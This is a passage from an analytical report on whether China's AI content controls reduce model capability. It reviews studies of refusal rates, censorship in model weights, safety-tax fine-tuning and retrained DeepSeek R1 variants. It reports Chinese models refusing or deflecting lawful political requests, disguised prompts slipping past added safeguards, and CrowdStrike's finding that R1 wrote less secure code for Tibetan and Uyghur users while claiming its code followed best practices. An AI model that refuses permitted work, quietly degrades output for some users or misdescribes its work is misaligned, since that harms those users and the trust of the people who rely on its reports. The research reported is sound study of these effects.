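The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because models tend to be influenced most by the text they are trained on last. Waight and colleagues present it as evidence of a plausible mechanism and do not claim that it reproduces commercial training. The experiment is also a poor test of the starvation argument, which concerns text that censors have removed, because the researchers added propaganda to the training data. They also measured how favourable the model's answers were, not whether it got worse at mathematics.

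Their tests of American models are more informative about capability. Claude and GPT models could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media and described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The larger model in each family showed the stronger slant, with the Chinese answer more favourable 69 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus, and 73 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. One of the researchers has since reported on the site solomonmg that current models complete the state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the original ones. If absorbing state text seriously damaged general ability, it would be odd for the more capable models to have absorbed more of it. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because larger models also memorise more of everything else.

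### What Chinese developers can train on

The Great Firewall stops people in China from opening Wikipedia, but it doesn't stop Chinese laboratories from using datasets already collected abroad. *CCI4.0* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining dataset of about 35 terabytes released by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It has 22.5 terabytes of English web text and 5.2 terabytes of Chinese. The rest includes mathematics, encyclopedia text, scientific papers and code, and a separate part consists of worked reasoning. The English text comes from a foreign collection, Nemotron-CC, and the sources listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, include other foreign collections such as StarCoder's code.

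DeepSeek or Alibaba may train on quite different mixtures of data, but the dataset shows what is openly available to a developer in Beijing. The national standard's filtering rules and its 5 percent limit would apply to the foreign text too.

If political filters removed a tenth of the Chinese text in this dataset and 1 percent of the English, the developer would lose about 0.75 terabytes, or 2 percent of the total. Both filtering rates are guesses, and the one for Chinese is meant to be high. Most of the lost text would be news, commentary and history, which a model doesn't need in order to learn to program.

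The filters matter even less in post-training, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 credits with a growing share of capability gains. Much of that training uses mathematics and coding problems, which rarely contain anything a political censor would remove. Distillation from American models also avoids the filters, because those models learned from a web that Chinese censors did not control.

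This reply works better for mathematics and programming than for law, recent history, economics or political forecasting, where the missing pages may hold facts that a model can't infer from other text. Careless filtering could also do wider damage, because a crude keyword list throws out harmless pages that contain a listed term. How much this happens depends on how the laboratories set their filters, and it can't be determined from the standard's numbers.

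### The state's own corpus

The government also supplies text it has already approved. A committee of the Cyber Security Association of China released the first batch on 20 December 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus*. Version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus followed on 15 September 2026. The association produced it under the CAC's guidance with the national computer emergency response centre and companies including Baidu, iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026). Developers get access by registering and verifying their identity.

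Despite the similar name, this dataset is separate from the Beijing Academy's CCI4.0 and much smaller. It holds 120 gigabytes, about 2 percent of the size of the Chinese text in CCI4.0 and 0.3 percent of the size of the whole dataset. A developer could use it to save some checking or to give a model a reliable source of official language, but it can't replace the open web.

Other state-backed datasets are meant more directly to improve models' abilities. One for cybersecurity work was released at the same September event, according to 网易's *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026). The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented its AoCang corpus in Shanghai in 2026. It contains research papers, patents, scientific data and books in fields from mathematics to astronomy. Qu Jiansheng, who directs the library that led the project, said it could fill gaps in models' specialist knowledge and correct errors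 in their logic. Material like this is closer to what frontier models need, and almost none of it is politically sensitive.

### Blocked search and the people who build models

Censorship could also slow AI by making researchers less productive, and the evidence for this harm is stronger. Kong, Lin and colleagues found that Chinese companies' innovation declined in both quantity and quality after Google abruptly ended its search service in China in 2010, and the effect lasted. Companies that relied more on foreign technology saw larger falls in patent filings, patent citations and citations per patent.

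In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Zheng and Wang studied how individual inventors were affected by a later event, China's unexpected blocking of Google in 2014. They matched patents from China with similar ones from nearby regions and compared how the two groups changed after the block. Inventors in China became less likely to draw on ideas far from their own field, and the economic value of their inventions fell. These results count against some observers' expectation that the block would affect only public opinion because researchers could still go directly to scientific sites and databases.

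Both studies rely on sudden changes that the companies and inventors did not choose, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of two encyclopedias. But they cover companies and inventors in general, more than a decade ago, and AI researchers are probably less exposed. Kong and colleagues found a stronger effect where firms had fewer alternative sources of foreign information, and AI researchers have plenty, because researchers abroad post many of their papers and much of their code publicly. An engineer who already knows which paper to read hardly needs Google to find it. Zheng and Wang describe a loss of useful ideas from unfamiliar fields, which is harder to avoid and could still affect a laboratory looking for a new method.

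Any disadvantage this causes Chinese laboratories comes from the Great Firewall, which is much older than the rules on generative AI. The Firewall would remain even if China abolished the filing requirement and the data filters.

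## How do Chinese models censor, and how far does it reach?

When a Chinese chatbot won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the model may have refused, or separate software may have blocked or deleted its answer. Users often can't tell which. The difference matters for capability because censorship changes the model's weights only when it is done through training.

### Telling a filter from a trained refusal

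If a model is open-weight, researchers can separate the censorship in its weights from any the developer adds on its website. They download the weights and run them on their own machines, without the developer's filters, so any censorship that remains must be in the weights. If the same model is stricter on the developer's website, the developer has added something there, such as a filter, hidden instructions or further training. Outsiders can't make this comparison if the developer keeps the weights private.

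In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Without web access, the downloadable version answered questions about Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom in line with the government's positions. On Moonshot's international website, the model began answering some questions using foreign sources, then stopped midway and displayed a refusal. Colville and colleagues connect these refusals to an algorithm that screens for "illegal and harmful information", which Moonshot filed with the CAC in March 2024.

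The website was sometimes more open than the underlying model. On religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, it gave balanced answers and cited organisations such as Human Rights Watch, probably because it could search the web.

These controls can still apply to users abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York. All three kept strictly to Beijing's official narratives.

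### How often Chinese models refuse

The most careful comparison of refusal rates is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They wrote the questions in June 2023, drawing on Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

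When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the GPT or Llama models reached 3 percent. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model that Pan and Xu tested in 2025. The other three figures are for models from 2023.

Some answers were useless even when the model didn't refuse. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. Some answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

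A mistake like that could come from censorship training or from a gap in the text the model learned from. Pan and Xu tried to separate the two causes by asking the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

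Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that Chinese search engines cover openly. Chinese models refused these far less often than the rest, and the gap with American models shrank. If the Chinese models refused because they were technically weaker or more cautious in general, they should have refused both groups of questions about equally often.

Both results suggest that developers restrict political answers on purpose, mostly after pretraining. They don't show whether developers use training or filters, because Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, where a company can also filter answers. Pan and Xu also don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the 2023 Measures, refused least of the four. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower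 refusal rate.

### What is in the weights

In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues looked for censorship in the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took sensitive topics from an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them, nine-tenths of them from Reddit and Twitter. They threw out any question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, so that ordinary safety refusals would not count as censorship. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored.

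R1 openly refused fewer than 3 percent of these. It skipped its reasoning on the others and produced a stock statement favourable to China. For instance, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

Naseh and colleagues then gave the same questions to other Chinese models:

| Model | Developer | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
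|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100%, because R1's censorship decided which questions to keep |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | DeepSeek | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 0.13% (13 clear refusals) |

Choosing the questions this way makes R1 look stricter relative to the others than a neutral set would. But on a fresh set of 30 questions for each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 still censored more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 topics. The figure for QwQ counts only clear refusals, so it could miss some slanted answers, though Naseh and colleagues saw no strong pattern of censorship in the model. QwQ was much stricter when they used it on its official website, so Alibaba was evidently doing most of its censoring outside the weights.

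DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model. Pretraining data therefore can't explain the difference between them, which must come mainly from post-training.

A model can learn to censor with very little training. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other political subjects and more often answered science questions without any reasoning, although its test scores hardly changed.

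Researchers can also look for censorship by comparing R1's visible reasoning with its final answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had targeted. Twelve requests (1.9 percent) produced only an error message or a blank. For another 72 topics (about 11 percent), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's keywords.

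These rates are far lower than those in *R1dacted*, partly because Qiu and colleagues treated an answer as censored only if every keyword had disappeared. A stock speech about Taiwan would therefore count as uncensored as long as it named Taiwan. Their measure can also wrongly count an answer as censored when it discusses a topic in different words.

To find out what R1 was leaving out of its answers, researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write answers from R1's reasoning and compared them with R1's own. V3's answers often included words such as "objective", "fact" and "transparency" that R1's lacked. Some of this difference may be stylistic, and V3 has some censorship of its own.

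### The same model in another language

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scores models by the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that their answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as R1-0528's, an updated R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Even with this heavy censorship in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to CAISI.

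In an earlier evaluation, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did.

CAISI's results suggest that people who use Chinese models in English meet much less censorship. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found the reverse on one subject. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status and counted an answer as a pass if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 each passed one fewer in English than in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature who also scored the answers, suspects that developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. A simpler possible explanation is that the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not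 on the mainland, and this may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text. It is hard to conclude more from ten questions.

### From refusal to reframing

A model can also answer at length and tell the story the government prefers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from refusal in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine open-weight models that accept images, seven of them Chinese, mostly by asking the models to describe politically sensitive pictures. One answer called a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue a "military parade".

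Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer overall and this kind of reframing became much more common:

| Model | Refused | Favoured the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The true rates of reframing are probably higher, because Yang and colleagues used AI judges to label the answers, and the judges missed more than half of the cases that most human raters marked as reframing. The human raters also often disagreed with one another about reframing.

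It is less clear whether Alibaba set out to replace refusals with propaganda. The newer models' answers were about four times as long, which leaves more room for slanted phrases. Reframing also depended on recognising a picture's subject, so a model that recognises more pictures can reframe more of them even if its political training stays the same. The four models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture.

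Colville and colleagues saw a different change in Qwen's text models. Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages and slanted its answers on other subjects more subtly. Qwen3 flatly refused, often in official phrasing, to answer questions that Qwen2.5 had handled. It aggressively defended the government's actions in Xinjiang when answering in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International in Thai and Hindi.

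Refusal is still common in newer, much larger models. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 for help with lawful, peaceful political activities. The versions of each request differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, the models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy. They refused 28.5 percent of the requests set in invented places, so the presence of a place name alone doesn't explain the result. American models refused 23 percent of the requests about China and none of the foreign ones.

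In Chinese, the models often avoided the request without refusing it. For example, they sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was no help. Such deflections made up 23 percent of their Chinese answers and 2 percent of their English ones. Counting only refusals will therefore underestimate censorship in Chinese.

### Facts the models still hold

Censored models often contain the facts they deny. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models frequently gave false answers but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. A model is unlikely to guess detailed historical facts, so it must have learned them in training and then learned to suppress them.

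Qwen3's correct answers also show that Alibaba did not remove everything about these events from the training text. At least for these well-known subjects, the data filters let a good deal through, and Alibaba censored the model in post-training. More obscure events, which appear on few pages even before filtering, may be missing from the training text altogether.

Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what models can recognise and what they refuse. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests for help criticising a government, even when the user wasn't trying to organise anyone. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as involving no mobilisation 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify some of them. The refusals were broader than necessary if the aim was only to prevent collective action, and poor understanding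 was not the reason.

### How much of a model's work it touches

The models censor heavily on Chinese politics but little on almost any other subject. Qiu and colleagues detected no censorship in R1's answers on 22 technology and science topics, 15 environmental and rural topics, or 20 control topics unrelated to China, although these groups are small and the measure was crude. Censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues saw none when they asked R1 to summarise or translate deleted articles rather than answer questions about them.

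Censorship sometimes affects questions that aren't political. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Historians, journalists and policy analysts who work on China will run into such problems regularly, but programmers hardly ever will.

No company publishes the share of its requests that concern sensitive Chinese politics. If it were 2 percent, which is a guess and probably a high one, a model that refused 36 percent of those requests would refuse about 7 of every 1,000 requests overall. That figure leaves out any harm that censorship training might do to the model's answers to the other 993.

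Capable Chinese models differ enormously in how heavily their weights are censored, which makes any harm from censorship training harder to blame on the rules. QwQ-32B performed about as well as R1 on reasoning tasks with a twentieth of the parameters, and when run directly from its weights it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. DeepSeek also released distilled versions of R1 with almost no censorship. Chinese developers could evidently publish strong models with lightly censored weights and rely on filters for the public service. If censorship training does weaken a model, part of the harm comes from the developer's choice of method, and the developer could avoid that part without any change in the law.

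Alibaba seems to have used that freedom less over time. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 carry more political training in their weights than earlier Qwen models. They are also more capable, but Alibaba changed so much else between generations that the comparison can't show how much, if at all, the extra censorship reduced their capability.

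## Does training a model to censor make it worse at reasoning and coding?

Before-and-after tests of a single model are more informative than comparisons between successive Qwen models. Researchers train a finished model to refuse more or fewer requests, then give the original and retrained versions the same tests. Crude refusal training can severely damage a model's reasoning, while careful training does much less harm. The tests closest to Chinese political censorship found small losses or none, though the companies that ran them had reasons to want that result.

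### Why refusal training could affect other skills

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it can damage both. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) rejects the common idea that fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral core.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the resulting loss, the safety tax, a formal definition. Let $J(\theta)$ be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks when its weights are $\theta$. If the weights are $\theta_0$ before refusal training and $\theta$ afterwards, the tax is

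$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

A model that falls from 63 to 56 has a tax of 7. A model that improves has a tax of zero.

The same paper shows when a single step of refusal training makes reasoning worse. Let $g_r$ be the list of weight changes that training on reasoning examples produces, and $g_s$ the list that training on refusal examples produces. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss in reasoning is roughly $-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$, where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The loss is positive only when that sum is negative, meaning the two kinds of training push the weights in opposing directions.

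In a toy model with two weights, suppose training on reasoning examples raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while training on refusal examples lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 1. Multiplying the two changes to each weight and adding the products gives −0.5, and the negative sum means the refusal step does some harm to reasoning. If refusal training changed only the second weight, the sum would be zero and the model could learn to refuse without harming reasoning, at least to a first approximation. The theory can't establish which case applies to political censorship, so the effect has to be measured.

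Training a model on enough refusals may also teach it to cut its reasoning short on other tasks. Reasoning models solve hard problems by writing out long chains of thought, but refusals often contain almost no reasoning. The small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained to censor showed slight signs of this problem, with little effect on its scores.

### How large the loss can be

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "safety tax" for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every answer has the same short thought followed by a flat refusal, and another on SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning before the answer. To measure how much reasoning ability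 each version lost, they tested it on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics of mixed difficulty).

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
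| s1.1-32B plus DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal training lowered the model's average score by 31 points, leaving it worse than before it was trained to reason. The training took ten minutes on eight chips. SafeChain training lowered the average by only 7 points but left many more harmful answers. The pattern held for two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, although SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point.

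There are good reasons to doubt that Chinese political training has effects like DirectRefusal's, though it would slow the country's AI severely if it did. Huang and colleagues trained in two separate stages, reasoning first and refusals afterwards, with no reasoning examples in the second stage to preserve that skill. They call this a simplified version of how companies work, and they quote DeepSeek's account of R1, in which the last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. A laboratory whose flagship model lost 31 points would also change its training recipe rather than release the model.

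The harmful questions in this experiment weren't about Chinese politics, either, so the tax they caused is one that American developers face too.

### How developers can shrink it

One fix changes the training examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that refusal examples do damage because another model or a person wrote them in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained. They had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained it on the rest.

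Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average on four exams from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. When trained on the rewritten examples instead, the model averaged 48.7 percent and refused almost as reliably. Rewriting STAR-1, another set of refusal examples, raised the average only from 40.7 to 44.1 percent. Short thinking can't be the whole cause of the tax, because a third set, which has the model work through a structured assessment of each request, did nearly as much harm before rewriting as DirectRefusal did. Even the best rewritten set lowered the model's average by 9 points.

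Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which they interpret as a sign that refusal training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to instil censorship about Taiwan, which suggests that political censorship may work the same way. If so few political examples are enough, a developer has little reason to use the heavy training that does the most damage.

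Sun and colleagues changed the training procedure. They mix refusal examples with mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, and at each step they check whether the two sets of changes conflict. If they do, the method adds just enough of the reasoning update to the refusal update to bring the sum $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ back to zero. The corrected refusal update is

$$g_s + c\,g_r, \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{|\langle g_s, g_r\rangle|}{\langle g_r, g_r\rangle}.$$

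In the toy model, this cancels the 0.5 cut to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step. Smaller effects can still add up over a long run, though the paper proves an upper limit on them.

On three distilled versions of R1, average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, so the loss of ability had practically vanished. The method also worked on the full 671-billion-parameter R1, in a 500-step run on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips. The full model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

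A model can keep its mathematical ability and still refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, which exam scores don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, which at first refused about 5 percent of such requests. After their safety training it refused 48 percent, or 22 percent if they included harmless examples in the training. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), an earlier method subtitled "without Compromising Reasoning Capability", produced a model that refused 65 percent. An engineer whose work involves something that sounds dangerous or political would notice these refusals much sooner than a one-point drop on MMLU.

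### Adding censorship to R1

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 they retrained to meet Chinese content rules. DeepSeek was apparently not involved. Huawei said the model blocked nearly 100 percent of common harms, including politically sensitive content, and lost less than 1 percent of R1's performance, according to Reuters.

Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* describes training that resembles the gentler methods above. The developers built Chinese and English examples from Chinese and foreign laws and "core values", and gave each one a chain of reasoning as well as a safe reply. They used supervised training first, then reinforcement learning.

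A loss under 1 percent is good evidence that a developer can add a lot of content control to a strong model without making it much worse. It is weaker evidence that political censorship does no harm to reasoning or coding, partly because of what the exams measured. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes them as tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about counterfactual situations. *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, an AI Track article drafted with AI help, names MMLU, GSM8K and CEVAL. If that is right, the mathematics was at primary-school level, which is what GSM8K covers, and none of the three exams tests coding.

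Easy tests can reveal a collapse in ability, such as the drop in GSM8K scores from 81 to 27 percent that Xie and colleagues saw after crude refusal training. Such tests are poor at revealing subtler harm because a strong model gets nearly everything right. If its score falls from 95 to 94 percent, the score is only about 1 percent lower, but the model makes 20 percent more mistakes, and those may be on the hard questions that matter at the frontier.

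The training also covered 14 kinds of harm, from toxic speech to incitement to crime, so nobody can tell how much of the small loss came from politics. Huawei measured the effect of adding more censorship to R1, which already censored heavily, so any damage from DeepSeek's own political training was already in the baseline. The added restraint was also fairly shallow, and its success rate fell to 40 percent when testers disguised their requests. Censorship that held up better might reduce performance more.

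China Unicom, a state-owned telecom company, ran a similar test with harder exams. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned R1 and its six distilled versions on about 50,000 examples, then tested them on a Chinese safety test whose five areas include discrimination, commercial violations and "violation of values". The political part of the training clearly worked, as R1's accuracy at recognising incitement to separatism rose by 72 points, more than in any other category.

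R1's score on GPQA fell by 1.8 points, the worst result among the seven models, while one distilled model gained 5 points. On MATH-500, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. Coding was the only subject in which every model got worse, by between 0.3 and 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Zhang and colleagues consider this decline small compared with the gain in safety. But it deserves more attention when judging whether content controls slow China's frontier AI, because a decline in all seven models doesn't look like chance, and coding is one of the skills that laboratories compete on hardest.

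The political content may not have caused the coding losses, though. The 50,000 examples mixed safety material with reasoning exercises, which the team added to protect the models' abilities. Fine-tuning R1 on another team's reasoning exercises could lower its coding scores even if the safety material had no effect.

### Taking it out again

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its Chinese censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 topics censored in China, collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored answers, and trained the model to answer them factually. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports that the new model performed about as well as R1 in mathematics and reasoning, and the company concludes that removing the censorship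 had no effect on core reasoning.

Perplexity's test is more specifically political than Huawei's or China Unicom's, since Perplexity chose its topics because China censors them. Removing the censorship didn't raise R1's scores, as it should have if censorship were continuously holding back the model's reasoning.

Equal scores have other possible explanations. Political training might do damage that retraining can't repair. Or removing the censorship may have helped a little while the retraining hurt a little, and the two effects cancelled out. Perplexity hasn't disclosed where its new answers and chains of reasoning came from. If a stronger model wrote them, they could have improved the retrained model's abilities. The claim also covers only mathematics and reasoning, not coding.

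Huawei and Perplexity both had a commercial interest in finding no loss, Huawei to promote its chips for training compliant models and Perplexity to promote its uncensored version of R1. But they made opposite changes to R1 and both found almost no change in performance, and China Unicom found losses of only a few points on harder exams. All three companies are unlikely to have missed a loss of 10 or 20 points, though they could easily have missed one of 1 or 2 points.

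### Less secure code for Tibet

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Its researchers gave R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks, varying only the opening instruction, which told the model whom it was coding for. The instruction had 121 wordings, naming, for example, a bank, a company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. Each model got every combination of task and wording five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The researchers ran R1 from its downloaded weights, without DeepSeek's filters. Another AI model graded the code for security flaws. In a sample of 85, its verdicts on vulnerable code matched a human's 91 percent of the time.

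When the instruction had no added wording, 19 percent of R1's programs were vulnerable. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent had severe flaws. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%".

When asked for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and produced invalid code, yet its response claimed the code followed PayPal's best practices. It built a website for a Uyghur community with no working login protection, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Its site for a football fan club had less serious flaws. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning the program in detail.

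CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. On this hypothesis, pro-government training led R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this affected the quality of its work for these groups as well as what it said about them. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause.

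Other explanations would fit the Tibet figure about as well:

- The comparison changes two things at once. The 19 percent baseline has neither Tibet nor an industrial control system in it, and code for industrial equipment might be less secure wherever the equipment is. The fair comparison is with an industrial control system based in the United States or nowhere in particular.
- R1 may have picked up the association from its pretraining text. If web pages that mention Tibet or Uyghurs together with software tend to be about hacked or amateur websites, a model could imitate them without any political training.
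- Luck may have helped. Each wording produced 250 programs, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed ones where the baseline predicts 47 or 48. Treating the programs as independent, a gap that large between two groups of 250 arises by chance about 3 percent of the time, and with some 120 wordings to compare, three or four such gaps should turn up anyway.

Chance doesn't explain why the significant results included Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, where we would expect them if the cause were political. The first two explanations fit this pattern better.

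Another result casts some doubt on CrowdStrike's hypothesis. A smaller version of R1, distilled into Meta's Llama, showed much the same pattern and was often more extreme. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that R1's distilled versions censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions that R1 censored. If political training caused the insecure code, distillation must have passed on the bias but almost none of the open censorship. That is possible, since distillation can pass on habits nobody notices. But an association already present in ordinary web text, which both models learned from, seems at least as likely an explanation.

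Even if the hypothesis is right, the harm depends on trigger words in the prompt. CrowdStrike calls R1 a very capable coding model when they are absent. Suppose one coding request in a thousand mentions one of these groups, which is surely too high. An extra 8.2 points on those requests comes to about eight more flawed programs per 100,000. That matters a great deal to a Uyghur organisation whose programmer uses R1, but hardly at all to a laboratory using its own model to build the next one. The study would be evidence that political training slows frontier AI only if that training had also raised the 19 percent baseline. The experiment can't show that it did, because every R1 program in it came from a model that already had the political training.

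### The experiment that would settle it

All of these tests begin with a finished model. A more direct measurement would take one pretrained model and post-train it in two separate runs. Both runs would use the same reasoning problems, computing power and ordinary safety examples about weapons, pornography and personal data. One run would add political examples until the model passed the Chinese standard's refusal tests. The other would add an equal number of examples that answer the same political questions plainly, so that the models differ in what they learned about politics but not in how much they trained.

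Lin asks which behaviours change when developers apply or remove fine-tuning while the outside filters stay fixed. To test reasoning and coding this way, researchers would leave the filters off and compare the two models on work near the frontier, such as unpublished mathematics, research-level science and software projects that take many hours of independent work. R1's tests date from a time when a good score on competition problems was still notable. Long tasks might reveal a small loss of ability more readily, because errors too rare to notice in single answers can add up over hundreds of steps.

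AIME24 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If both models get about half the questions right, researchers would need roughly 20,000 independent answers from each to tell a true 1-point loss from noise. Giving both models the same questions would reduce that number. The researchers should also repeat each training run a few times, because two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models.

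If the censored model scored lower on this work, that would be the first solid sign that political training slows China's AI, and the size of the gap would indicate how much it matters. The next step would be to repeat the run with rewritten examples or with Sun and colleagues' correction. If that closed the gap, the training method would be more to blame than the censorship rules. If the two models scored the same even on the long tasks, that would nearly rule out the possibility that political training slows China's AI by making models worse at reasoning and coding.

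Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan test comes close to this experiment on a small scale. DeepSeek or Alibaba could run it at full scale because they have the pretrained models, the political examples and the chips. They probably know part of the answer already, because a developer that tests its model before and after each stage of training will see how much performance is lost at each stage.

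## Do content controls explain why Chinese models trail American ones?

American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later. Content controls could explain most of that lag or none of it. In 2023 and 2024, several commentators expected the controls to matter a great deal.

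### What people expected

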